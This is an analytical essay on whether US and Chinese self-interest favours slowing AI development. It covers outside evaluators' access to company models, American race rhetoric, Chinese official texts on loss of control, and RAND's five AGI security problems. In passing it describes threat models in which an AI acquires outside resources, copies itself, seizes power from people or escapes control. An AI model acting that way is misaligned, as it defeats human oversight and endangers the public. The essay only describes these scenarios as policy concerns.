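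The companies' later actions are better evidence of concern than a signature, because letting outsiders see confidential work has real drawbacks. In October Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, access similar to that of its own employees. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic may require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it was bringing in METR and three other organisations to examine its models' alignment, its safeguards and its monitoring. These steps came soon after both the accord and the break-ins, and either could have prompted them. They might also serve the companies' shared interest in slowing down together, since a rival is more likely to trust an assessor's report than a press release.

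### What the American government says about the race

Official American policy treats AI primarily as a contest. The government's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 set the goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", and Trump has since declared that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!", as Rendall and colleagues record. They also cite his administration's determination to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". The Pentagon memo that put speed ahead of concerns about "imperfect alignment" is part of the same policy.

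The government's action plan does call for research into how AI systems work internally and how to keep them under control, on the grounds that armed forces can't rely on a system whose behaviour they can't predict. This selfish motive for investing in safety gives the government a reason to fund research that makes AI more usable in war, but no reason to build AI more slowly.

Rivalry is therefore the most visible motive in American policy, and officials' own words support that reading. It is harder to tell what they believe about the risk of losing control, because a government might behave this way if it thought the risk was negligible or if it feared a Chinese victory almost as much as a disaster.

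### What Chinese officials say about loss of control

Chinese official texts mention loss of control more directly. The Global AI Governance Initiative, which Xi Jinping announced in October 2023, calls for AI to remain under human control at all times. In September 2024 a national standards committee published an *AI Safety Governance Framework* that warns that a future AI might acquire outside resources on its own, copy itself, become self-aware and try to seize power from people. The second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of its guiding principles. In April 2025 Xi told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brought unprecedented risks and had to be safe, reliable and controllable.

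These texts show that Chinese officials have recognised the danger to their own country, as the argument from self-interest requires, but not how much progress China would give up to avoid it. The framework is guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring it. The Chinese government also censors the internet, so by "controllable" it may also mean politically obedient. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require output to uphold "core socialist values", and it would have political reasons to want control over AI even if superintelligence were impossible.

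Rendall and colleagues conclude that China is not racing towards superintelligence, and its economic plans are some evidence for this. In August 2025 its cabinet, the State Council, set targets for AI use, including 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and 90% by 2030. China can pursue these targets with AI that is far from superintelligent. But American export controls have also limited its supply of advanced chips, so its apparent restraint may partly reflect an inability to race.

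### Shared dangers and rival ambitions

Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND describe five security problems that AGI could create: it could produce a decisive new weapon, shift the balance of power more gradually, help non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, act as an independent agent that people cannot control, or make the world less stable while countries compete for it. Their colleagues Michael Chase and William Marcellino have since examined American and Chinese incentives for conflict, competition and cooperation on each problem.

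The argument from self-interest applies very unevenly to the five. Neither government wants a terrorist to engineer a plague or an AI system to escape, since either event could kill its own citizens whichever country's technology caused it. The argument is weaker for a decisive weapon, because one side gains what the other loses. Instability falls in between, since both would suffer in a war but each might gain by frightening the other.

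One system could raise all five problems together, so a government cannot easily slow down the part of AGI that might escape control while speeding up the part that might win a war. It can still cooperate on a few narrower matters without slowing down, such as warning the other side about an accident or keeping dangerous biological data out of training. An agreement on these would be useful, but it would be little evidence that either government is willing to give up progress for safety.

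### The 2026 summit and its aftermath

Trump and Xi's diplomacy in the autumn of 2026 fits this pattern. The "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that their governments agreed to hold in September requires little of either side and commits them to nothing, so a government might agree to it because it fears losing control, wants to learn about its rival or wants a summit to look successful.

Within days, Trump had refused to work with China on AI safeguards, a more demanding form of cooperation than his accord with the six American companies. The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026), dated 2 October, reports the refusal alongside the accord, in which he asked the companies for safeguards as an alternative response to public concern about AI.

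Pressure from a rival is the most natural explanation for Trump's refusal. He may have thought that joint work would strengthen China's AI, or that a Chinese victory would be about as bad as a disaster. But he may also have doubted that joint work would achieve anything, or wanted to keep something back for later negotiations, and we can't tell which from his refusal alone.

Trump and Xi's November promise to keep humans in charge of military AI resembles one Xi and President Biden made in 2024 to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Each government has a selfish reason to want such a rule, because a weapon that fires without orders could start a war that neither chose. The agreement also doesn't require either country to slow its AI development.
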